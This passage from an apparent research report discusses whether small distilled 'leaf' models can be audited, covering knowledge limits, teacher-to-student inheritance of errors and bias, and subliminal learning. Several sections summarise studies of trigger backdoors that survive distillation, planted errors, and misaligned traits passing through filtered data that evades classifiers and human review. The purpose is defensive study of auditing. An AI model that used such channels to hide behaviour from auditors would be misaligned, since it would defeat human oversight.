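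The maintenance leaf would face the same problem. Plants differ on when a worn belt counts as a fault, and a general model can't predict the standard a particular plant uses. A small model trained on that plant's past reports might learn it.

Size still helps when labels are scarce. With 500 training examples, fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa closed a median of 59% of the gap between Jev and the papers' methods, while a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that fine-tuned classifiers tend to beat untrained large models when there is enough labelled data, but that training on few examples gives unstable results. A plant with a few hundred labelled reports might therefore find that a small leaf doesn't work well enough and have to use a larger one.

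### Unusual inputs and missing knowledge

A specialist may lose its advantage when the inputs change. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuned models beat general ones on familiar kinds of examples but lost their lead on unfamiliar ones. General models given a few examples in the prompt did better on the unfamiliar ones. Christou and Tsoumakas tested their specialists only on the kinds of text used in training and make no claim about their performance on other kinds.

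One reason is shortcut learning, which *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) describes as relying on superficial patterns in a dataset instead of the general rule. Suppose the night shift at a plant writes most of the fault reports and always uses capital letters. A maintenance leaf could score well by treating capitals as a sign of a fault, until a day-shift technician started using them too. Large models can also learn shortcuts, but a small specialist has less other knowledge to use.

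Background knowledge is a more basic limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 facts that they could not work out by reasoning, ranging from well known to very obscure. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, but among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones did not detectably know more than older ones of the same size.

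Li cites estimates that a language model can store about two to four bits of facts per parameter. The founding year of an institution takes about nine bits, because it could be any of roughly 500 years and 2⁹ is 512. At that rate, 432 parameters could hold

432 × 2 / 9 ≈ 96 to 432 × 4 / 9 = 192

founding years, with no room left for anything else. The estimates come from far larger networks, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why nobody should expect an auditable leaf to know much about the world.

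Small models do worst on rare facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that a model's recall of scholarly references depends on both its size and how common the topic is in its training data. Below a certain point, models mostly make up plausible answers. In medicine, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports expert accuracy of 86.5% on three sets of questions. A model with 20 billion parameters scored 9.5 points lower, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 21.3 points lower.

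Specialist training can help here too. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medicine scored 88.2% on medical tests, compared with 24% for general Llama models, which is about what guessing would score on four-choice questions. The Llama model in *From Small to Large* scored about 65%, so the benefit of medical training is probably smaller than that comparison suggests.

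A decomposed system can often avoid the problem by keeping facts outside the model. For example, a bearing temperature of 95 °C may indicate a fault in one machine but be normal in another. The plant can store each machine's limit in a table for code to look up, and the table is much easier to audit than a model that has memorized the limits. The leaf then only has to recognize that a sentence reports a temperature and identify the machine.

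### Exceptions and simple rules

The judgement a task requires, unlike the facts, may be impossible to write down briefly. Hendrycks and Hiscott raise this objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any explanation short enough for a person to grasp could capture its behaviour. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. A shorter account leaves out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

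They criticize attempts to explain large models, but part of their argument supports the case for small ones. They observe that if a short explanation of a model existed, it might be possible to make the model itself far simpler. Someone building a small model for a narrow task hopes to do exactly that. The objection therefore applies to a small model only if its task is full of exceptions.

Šuppa and Kopčan's results give some idea of how much written rules can recover. They used a program to search for better questions to ask Jev, and found 65 sentences in the improved questions that state a convention. Adding only these sentences to the original questions raised the score by 2.5 points, while the full set of improved questions raised it by 14.4, so most of the improvement came from something else. This is modest support for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the search may have missed conventions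 that a person could have stated.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models people can read are often as accurate as opaque ones on structured data, where each input is a list of meaningful quantities such as age or income. One of her examples predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or have more than three earlier offences at any age. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Rudin reasoned that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

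The two arguments are compatible. The arrest rules and COMPAS were both wrong about a third of the time, presumably because much of what leads to an arrest does not appear in the data. A more complicated model cannot learn exceptions that depend on missing information. But a photograph or a sentence usually contains enough information for a person to get the hard cases right, so a model that learns more exceptions becomes more accurate. Rudin's argument therefore applies to leaves that receive a few named quantities, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's applies to leaves that receive text, images or sound.

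The bids leaf is an extreme case of the first kind because its rule is exact. The rule may have exceptions, such as ties and withdrawn bids, but the auction house has to settle those in its terms anyway, and each adds a line or two to the program.

The maintenance leaf belongs mostly to the second kind. A readable model for it could give each word a score, add up the scores, and report a fault if the total is above zero. With 1,000 words this model has more parameters than ARC's network for ten bids, yet people can read it easily, because each number belongs to one word and the numbers are only added together. Suppose "leak" scores 2, "checked" −1, "none" −2 and the other words 0. These two reports then get the same total:

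- "Checked for leaks, none found": −1 + 2 − 2 = −1
- "Leak at seal. Checked stores, none left": 2 − 1 − 2 = −1

The model is right about the first but misses the fault in the second. Scoring pairs of words might fix this, but 1,000 words form 499,500 pairs, and some sentences would need longer combinations. The readable model would become the long list of exceptions that Hendrycks and Hiscott predict.

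The plant could also have technicians fill in a form with the machine's number, its temperature and whether it was running. A short rule might then be enough, because the data would be structured, but the technicians would be making the judgement that the leaf was supposed to make.

### Splitting a hard leaf

If a leaf is too hard for a tiny model, its builder can try to split it into simpler tasks, which sometimes works. For "belt has maybe a month left", one step could extract the remaining time, about 30 days, and code could compare it with the time until the next service. The plant's managers would then settle the point on which technicians would disagree by choosing a threshold that anyone can read. For "Pump 4 is doing it again", code could fetch the previous report on Pump 4 and count the new one as a fault if the previous one was.

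But some step has to detect that the first sentence is about remaining life and the second refers to an earlier report. That step receives every sentence the original leaf would have received, including misspelt ones and those about new machines. Ordinary code can sort them if it can use something explicit, such as a machine number. Otherwise the step needs much of the language understanding that made the original leaf's task hard, and the split has only moved the judgement to a different step.

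Proposals for systems of small specialists often rely on a more capable model to coordinate them. Belcak and colleagues argue that agents break problems into parts so simple that any advantage large models have in understanding language is of little use. In one of the designs they describe, however, a large model directs the work and small ones carry out the parts. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose "societies" of specialists in which a more broadly trained small model divides the query, distributes the pieces and combines the answers. Quirke and colleagues' routers are often trained models too. An auditor who understood every specialist would still have to trust the model that chose between them.

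Splitting a task into smaller questions does not guarantee better answers either. One of Šuppa and Kopčan's tasks was to choose among 1,154 medical codes, so they had Jev work down the existing hierarchy of codes step by step. It scored 32.9, compared with 54.0 for the paper's trained method. They did not report Jev's score without the split. The split may well have helped, but it did not make up for the lack of training.

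Models also do not necessarily do better when they split the work themselves. Karmakar and Chatterjee told four models to plan first, then carry out the plan and submit the result. All four did worse, by 5 to 33 percentage points. The model with the largest drop often wrote a careful plan and then answered in prose without calling any tools.

Šuppa and Kopčan had more success when they asked several questions about the same text and combined the answers with a simple weighted formula. With 500 labelled examples, this method, including an adjustment to Jev's probabilities, closed a median of 72% of the gap to the papers' methods. A maintenance leaf could work the same way, with questions such as whether the sentence says that something is not working, whether a check found nothing wrong, and whether a part will soon need replacing. People at the plant could read the questions and the weight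 of each answer, and change any weight they disagreed with. But Jev, or a model like it, would still answer the questions. To make the whole leaf auditable, a tiny network would have to answer each question instead, and deciding whether a sentence says that something is not working is hardly easier than deciding whether it reports a fault.

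## What a distilled model takes over from its teacher

A plant with too few labelled reports to train a small maintenance leaf probably has many more unlabelled ones that a large language model could label quickly. Training the leaf on these labels is a form of distillation, with the large model as teacher and the leaf as student. The student may pick up things from the teacher that nobody wanted. Premise 4 requires that this does not happen or that the audit finds it.

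### Three ways to distil

The standard method matches the teacher's output probabilities. A classifier computes a score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label) = exp(z(label) / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all labels)

T is the temperature, which the builder chooses. Suppose the maintenance leaf had three labels instead of two, and the teacher gave "belt has maybe a month left" a score of 4 for "needs attention soon", 2 for "fault" and 0 for "routine". The probabilities would be:

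| Temperature | Needs attention soon | Fault | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The higher temperature makes it easier for the student to learn that "fault" was the teacher's second choice, which the winning label alone would not reveal. Training then minimizes

loss = (1 − a) · (error on the correct labels) + a · T² · KL

KL = sum of p · log(p / q) over all labels

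where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T. KL is zero only if the two match. The factor T² makes up for the weaker corrections that softened probabilities produce, and a sets how much the teacher counts. A builder without correct labels sets a to 1.

A simpler method trains the student on the teacher's answers as if people had written them. It also works when the owner does not reveal the teacher's output probabilities.

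Builders can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activity. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) aligns particular circuits in a small Llama model with circuits in its teacher. This alignment would be very useful for audits if it copied a mechanism that people already understood. However, the paper's goal is to transfer abilities, not to prove that the circuits are equivalent.

### How often students disagree with their teachers

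*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a large enough student becomes a copy of its teacher. The students had the same design as their teachers, so they could in principle have matched them perfectly. The study measured agreement, the share of test inputs for which both networks rank the same label first.

Students agreed with their teachers on over 99% of handwritten digits. On small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, and the best result with any teacher and any training data was 86%. Students often agreed with a different teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own students did, so much of the agreement came from both networks being right, and little from copying.

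Students failed to match their teachers mainly because of the training procedure. In one experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it had trained on, and training it about 17 times longer raised this to only 83%. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of three-eighths the teacher's final parameters and five-eighths random numbers. Otherwise, training settled on a different solution and stayed there. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between how well students match their teachers and how well they perform.

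### Explaining the teacher or replacing it

Whether disagreement between student and teacher matters depends on what the student is for. Researchers sometimes distil a large model into a simple one to explain the large one. Every disagreement is then an error in the explanation, so at 86% agreement the explanation would be wrong for about one photograph in seven.

Even near-perfect agreement on familiar inputs would not show that a distilled model behaves like its teacher on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on new kinds of input than on familiar ones. They sometimes failed where the original succeeded and sometimes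 did better, and either difference makes them a bad guide to the original.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example of how this can happen. A network learned to recognize an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only the two directions in which its internal numbers varied most, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Recovering the hard feature required at least four directions.

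A student that runs as the leaf produces the answers itself, so the auditor needs to understand only the student. It can often disagree with its teacher, provided it does the task well. The drawback is that the teacher's record is only weak evidence about the student. Even if a plant has used the teacher for a year without missing a fault, the student may go wrong on different sentences.

### Mistakes on the task

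A student can learn its teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. In the mathematical model in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error. The students in the digit experiment came close to perfect imitation. Stanton and colleagues had trained the teachers on only 200 images, so the teachers were wrong about 15% of the time. The students disagreed with them on less than 1% of images, so they must have repeated more than 90% of the teachers' mistakes.

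The most likely mistake of this kind for the maintenance leaf is using the wrong standard for faults, because a student that imitates a general model well will apply that model's standard instead of the plant's.

The controlled study with models closest in size to the ones this report covers comes from particle physics. The models identify which jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions, came from a top quark. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled each of six teachers into five student designs of about 200,000 parameters. They also trained each design without a teacher, keeping everything else the same. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than the student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a jet, the student tended to repeat its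 own teacher's false alarm.

Distillation still removed many more false alarms than it added. When trained without a teacher, one student wrongly accepted 303 of the jets that the strongest teacher had correctly rejected, but only 100 when trained with that teacher. Distilling is therefore usually the better choice for a builder who wants fewer mistakes overall. But the remaining mistakes are harder to catch, because the teacher makes more of the same ones, and comparing the two models' answers does not reveal mistakes they share.

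Agarwal and colleagues also tested smaller students. One with 1,763 parameters matched a tagger with 2.1 million. Another design with 1,237 parameters gained nothing from any teacher. Neither did a very simple network with 433 parameters, which is almost exactly the size of ARC's bids network. Networks this small may lack the capacity to learn what a teacher could add.

### An error planted on purpose

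Whether a student picks up its teacher's mistake can depend on the details of the loss. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a task in which language models score eight items and return a list. They trained the teachers to end the list one item early about a fifth of the time, which the students almost never did on their own, and then checked whether the students picked up the error.

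In two of the methods they compared, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. One uses KL as defined above, or forward KL, which weights each difference by the teacher's probabilities. The other uses reverse KL, which swaps p and q and so weights by the student's. A third method trains on the teacher's answers. The last three columns show how far the student's error rate rose, in percentage points:

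| Student | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 | 20.0 |

The explanation lies in how strongly each method pushes the student toward something it rarely does. Let p now be the teacher's probability of ending early, 0.2, and q the student's, 0.0007. Leaving out the learning rate, the pushes are roughly

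forward: 2(p − q) ≈ 0.4

reverse: 2q(1 − q) · (log-odds of p − log-odds of q) ≈ 0.008

The reverse correction is multiplied by the student's own tiny probability, so it starts out about 50 times weaker than the forward correction. Li and colleagues tested this by enlarging the reverse correction to the size of the forward one at that single decision, and the error then passed from teacher to student. The formula does not predict how quickly the error passes on.

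Reverse KL mostly delays the error. With five times as much training, three of eight Qwen3 runs learned the error. Qwen3 students that started out making it in as few as 0.11% of their answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original training time. Reverse KL would probably not protect a leaf that starts from random parameters, because such a leaf at first gives every label a sizeable probability.

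Ordinary tests can miss an inherited error. Testers often make a language model choose the most likely token every time, but in use it may sample tokens according to their probabilities. The Qwen3 students looked nearly perfect when they always chose the most likely token, but with sampling they made the teacher's error as often as the teacher did.

### Memorized text and repeated phrases

A fault can also be more pronounced in a student than in a similar model trained without a teacher. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained large translation models and then trained smaller ones on the large models' translations. For comparison, they trained other models of the same size as the students on the original human translations.

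The distilled students translated better. However, of the training translations that a model reproduced exactly, the share it could produce in full from only part of the source sentence was 57% higher for the students, even though they had seen the original translations only where the teacher reproduced them. The students also got stuck repeating a phrase about 31% more often on average, though this varied a lot between languages.

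Dankers and Raunak briefly trained the teachers on half a million good examples before having them translate, which cut the students' repetition by 59% with little change in translation quality. The builder of a leaf could also correct the teacher first, if somebody knows which fault to correct.

### Unequal treatment of groups

A student may be accurate on average and still treat some groups worse than others. For example, a student that reads maintenance reports might miss more faults when technicians write in a second language. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) compared teachers with distilled students and students trained without distillation on three datasets, including photographs of faces and online posts labelled for hate speech. They found that distillation affected some classes more than others. Higher distillation temperatures made the students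 treat groups more equally, and at high temperatures a student could be fairer than its teacher.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that small students distilled from teachers already trained to reduce bias tended to be more biased than those teachers. The students mostly agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often diverged on new data. A builder who has corrected a bias in the teacher therefore has to check the correction in the student too, using inputs unlike the training data.

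Averages over groups can still hide a few unusual inputs. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) describes a way to find such inputs after pruning, which shrinks a network by removing parameters. The researchers compared many pruned and unpruned networks and picked out each image for which the most common answer differed between the two sets. This method doesn't require correct labels. A plant could adapt it by training several students and giving technicians the sentences on which most of the students disagree with the teacher. The builder would probably learn more from those sentences than from a random sample.

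### Behaviour set off by a trigger

Someone might tamper with a teacher so that it misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse almost every request that contained a trigger and to answer other requests normally. They then distilled these teachers without showing the students any examples of the triggered behaviour.

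Students trained on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests refused only about 1% of triggered requests, hardly more than before training. Students trained to match the teacher's output probabilities on the same ordinary requests refused 57.5% of triggered requests on average, and one refused 85.5%. These figures are for the trigger that transferred most readily. The probabilities presumably contain some information about what the teacher might have done, which its actual answers do not show.

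*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) also matched probabilities but found almost no transfer when the training data contained no triggered requests. The two studies used different kinds of trigger, which may explain the difference.

When 5% of the training requests contained the trigger, many students learned to respond to it, and the data often mattered more than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues measured selectivity, the response rate to the trigger minus the rate for similar harmless inputs. In one set of Llama experiments, distilled students scored 0.91, while students trained without a teacher, on the same requests with the planted response written into the data, scored 0.89. Some students also responded to a wider or narrower range of inputs than their teachers did, so testing the teacher gives poor evidence about the student.

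This is a reason to train a leaf on the teacher's answers rather than match its probabilities, at least when the builder does not trust the teacher. Answers still pass on ordinary mistakes, as the planted list error shows, but those mistakes are visible in the training data. This does not settle whether an audit of the finished leaf would find a trigger.

### Abilities outside the task

A maintenance leaf doesn't need to write software, and being able to would make it harder to audit. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied whether distillation can keep a teacher's unwanted abilities out of the student. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with several unlearning methods, which train a model further to remove an ability. The model seemed to have lost Korean but recovered it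 after a little training on Korean text.

A new network with random starting parameters then learned to imitate the suppressed model on unlabelled text. It kept the English but relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any Korean. Experiments with arithmetic, where the unwanted abilities were multiplication and division, gave similar results, though one unlearning method worked less well.

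Lee and colleagues showed that a student's starting parameters matter. They trained two students to imitate a model that had never learned an unwanted ability, until both matched it almost perfectly. One started from random parameters and the other from a model that had the ability. The second relearned the ability much faster, although its answers had shown no sign of it. A leaf made by fine-tuning an existing language model is therefore likely to keep abilities that tests do not reveal.

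Abilities can also pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on school science questions and had it respond to ordinary instructions. Training on those responses raised a 600-million-parameter student's score from 50.0% to 57.3% on science questions that the teacher had not trained on. When the teacher had no science training, the student scored 49.2%. The student also improved when the science-trained teacher's outputs were only numbers.

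These students started as trained language models from the teacher's family. A leaf that starts from random parameters and sees only one label per sentence would have much less opportunity to gain such abilities, though neither study tested one.

### Training a leaf from scratch

A builder can also train a new network without a teacher, using examples that people have chosen and labelled. The network then inherits nothing from a teacher, but it may still learn the labellers' habits or anything somebody has planted in the data. The advantage is that people can read the examples, but not a teacher's parameters.

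Models are usually less accurate when trained without a teacher. In the jet study, the best small design at 20,000 parameters wrongly accepted one background jet in 393 when trained without a teacher and one in 596 with the strongest teacher, so it made about 50% more false alarms without one. At 433 and 1,237 parameters, training without a teacher did not reduce accuracy. If this also holds for other tasks, the parts that people have the best chance of auditing are those that benefit least from a teacher. This evidence is weak because it comes from one task and a different design still benefited from a teacher at 1,763 parameters.

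Networks of this size take little computing time to train. Agarwal and colleagues ran 248 student trainings in about 1,500 hours on graphics processors, or six hours each, and had to compute the teachers' outputs only once. Labelling is likely to be a greater burden. The physicists had 1.2 million labelled jets for training, far more than the number of labelled reports at any plant. At ten seconds a sentence, technicians would need about 28 hours to label 10,000 reports. That seems feasible for one leaf but not for hundreds, especially if the conventions change. Technicians could also correct labels generated by the teacher, which would save time but might lead them to accept its mistakes.

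A leaf that reads free text may first need general training in the language, which means keeping unwanted material out of a much larger body of text. Perfect filtering would require labelling all of it, which is often impractical. Lee and colleagues instead suppress the unwanted ability, partly scramble the model's parameters with random noise, and then repair the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method was as resistant to relearning as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the data. It did less well on an existing model with 2 billion parameters, where other methods offered a similar trade-off and general test scores fell by about 5%. The researchers suspect that they trained that model too little after scrambling it.

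Conjecture's idea of teaching a language model patterns before facts would go further, because the builder would know where each piece of knowledge came from. Leahy and Alfour also want to record what the model concludes from each addition and undo any addition that has unintended effects, such as the model learning about human psychology from programmers' comments in code. They call the research highly speculative and report no results. In their own research, they instead fine-tuned existing models to try to predict what a model will conclude from a given set of facts.

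A small model for maintenance notes might be an easy place to test the idea, because ordinary code can store the facts about each machine and leave mostly patterns for the network to learn. The builder would still have to separate facts from patterns, and some things are both. For example, "leak" usually means a fault, which is a pattern in how technicians write and also a fact about pumps.

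## Traits passed on through unrelated training data

A builder who distrusts a teacher model can read its outputs and delete anything suspicious before training a small model on the rest. This precaution can fail with language models. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from training data that has no visible connection to that trait. A tiny model that starts from random parameters probably avoids this effect, but one made from an existing language model may not.

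### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers in a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384", so the data contained no words. They then fine-tuned the original model, without the instruction, on these lists and asked it about its favourite animal in many ways.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the *Nature* version of the study, the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time. This control shows that the preference came from the biased teacher's numbers and not from fine-tuning on numbers in general. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code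 instead of numbers, and when its preference came from fine-tuning instead of an instruction.

Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. In one experiment, a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and harmless-looking reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

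Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by asking language models to classify it, showing models many examples in a prompt, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. A model also does not acquire the trait by reading the data in a prompt.

In replies to readers, Cloud and colleagues say that they could not transmit some traits, such as wealth-seeking, and that a student of an owl-loving teacher may come to like other birds too. One reader repeated the experiment and found that the student also named the owl as its least favourite animal about 1% of the time, which the original model almost never did. Part of the effect may therefore be a greater tendency to say "owl".

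A teacher model can pass on skills as well as preferences, as in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment with science questions. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters in words answered everyday instructions unrelated to counting. A student from the same base model, trained on those answers, scored 16.8 percentage points above the base model's roughly 27% on letter counting, but far below the teacher's 97.6%. When fine-tuning was limited to the attention parts of both the student and a new teacher, the student reached 59.8%.

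### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose teacher and student have exactly the same parameters at first. The teacher then takes one small training step that strengthens a trait, which changes its parameters by

d = −ε · g

where g is the direction in which the error on the trait rises fastest, and ε is a small positive number.

Now the student receives any input at all and takes a step toward the teacher's output. Let J be the table that shows how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. Because the teacher's step was small, its output differs from the student's by about J · d. Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to this difference and to the parameter's influence on the output, so with squared error the student's parameters change by

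s = η · Jᵀ · (J · d)

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying the two changes together, parameter by parameter, and adding up the products gives

d · s = η · |J · d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the direction of the teacher's step. The student's error on the trait falls or stays the same, apart from effects that become negligible as the steps shrink. The error stays the same only if the teacher's step did not change the teacher's output on that input. The argument holds whatever the input is about.

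The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and the output a·x + b·y. Suppose the trait is a high output on the input (1, 1). The teacher starts with both parameters at 0, and its training step raises each to 0.1, so its output on (1, 1) is 0.2. Two students then learn from the teacher's output on an unrelated input, (2, −1), which is 0.1. With η = 0.1, this happens:

| | Student with the teacher's start | Student with a different start |
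|---|---|---|
| Parameters before | 0 and 0 | 0.3 and −0.2 |
| Own output on (2, −1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change in parameters | +0.02 and −0.01 | −0.14 and +0.07 |
| Output on (1, 1) before | 0 | 0.10 |
| Output on (1, 1) after | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The student that shares the teacher's starting point moves slightly toward the trait, while the second student moves away from it. Most of the second student's error on (2, −1) comes from its different starting point and is unrelated to the trait, so correcting that error can move the student either toward the trait or away from it.

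Cloud and colleagues explain that the theorem applies only to a single training step, with a student that sees the teacher's exact, unfiltered outputs. In their experiments, the language-model students took many steps on filtered samples. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats transfer through samples as the real puzzle, because a student that sees all the teacher's probabilities could be expected to copy a bias.

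One reader objected that the theorem is weak, because it allows the student to move at almost a right angle to the trait and hardly acquire it. Cloud and colleagues agreed that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone, but replied that ruling out half of all directions is still informative. They added that two leading language models of the time had wrongly answered that the student could move away from the teacher. The objection and the reply both seem right. The theorem explains why a shared starting point matters, but experiments are needed to measure how much of the trait passes on.

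### Learning digits from noise

The experiment closest to a tiny leaf uses a handwritten-digit classifier. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated Cloud and colleagues' version 100 times. The network has about 270,000 parameters, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three have no meaning.

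The teacher learns to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random parameters as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Although it never saw a digit or a label, the student classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

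All 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so when the teacher learns to read digits, its meaningless outputs change too. Training the student to match those outputs shifts its own hidden layers in a similar direction. The student's digit outputs can then use the changed layers to recognize digits, even though the weights of those outputs have not changed since the start.

Kitkana and Arora also checked whether the theorem's reasoning holds over many training steps. About 78% of the student's steps pointed toward better digit reading, but only slightly, since they were nearly at right angles to that direction. Removing the small helpful part from each step cut accuracy to 10%, although the student still matched the meaningless outputs just as well. These small effects, repeated over many steps, therefore accounted for most of what the student learned. A published countermeasure, which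 keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training, reduced accuracy only to 49%.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a network with one hidden layer. The student reached 75.2% accuracy when it started from the same weights as its teacher, but only 9.5%, no better than guessing, when it started from different weights.

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) showed that transfer depends on the student starting with the teacher's original output layers. A student with those layers but new random hidden layers still learned to read digits if it had enough meaningless outputs to match. Transfer worked even when the student had an extra hidden layer or a different kind of architecture. When they randomized the weights leading to the digit outputs, accuracy stayed at chance. Randomizing the weights leading to the meaningless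 outputs also seriously impaired transfer.

The two studies are consistent, because networks that start from independent random numbers do not share even their output layers. Brockers and colleagues' result weakens the claim that teacher and student must begin as the same network, but the two networks still need to share something.

### Teachers and students from different models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with language models, traits mostly failed to pass from teacher to student when the two had different base models, the models they were fine-tuned from. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which divide text into tokens the same way. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other. The researchers think both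 were trained from the same earlier version of a model.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) suggests that the signal carrying a trait may come from accidental connections among the teacher's parameters, which only a model that shares those connections could use. If the signal depended on meaning, a shared base model would not be necessary. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and a student with a different base model could learn that association too.

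To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's parameters and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. This supports the explanation based on accidental associations, but they tested only two models and generally eight animals. They also did not try giving teacher and student different noise, which should weaken transfer if this explanation is right.

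In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in roughly one fixed direction. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent cats by different directions, which would explain why transfer between them usually fails.

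Researchers disagree about how easily the effect occurs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model's parameters, and not when they trained all the parameters. The effect also tended to disappear when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer when all parameters are trained, so a builder cannot rely on full training to prevent it.

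Later work found that traits can sometimes pass between models with different base models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student was trained on one million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The student then named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. But in *Beyond Owls*, a student with a different base model from its teacher did not improve at letter counting.

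The most systematic test is by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They mostly used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, whose developers had varied the initial random parameters and the order of the training text. Each student learned from a biased teacher's numbers, and control students learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students:

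| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same text order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
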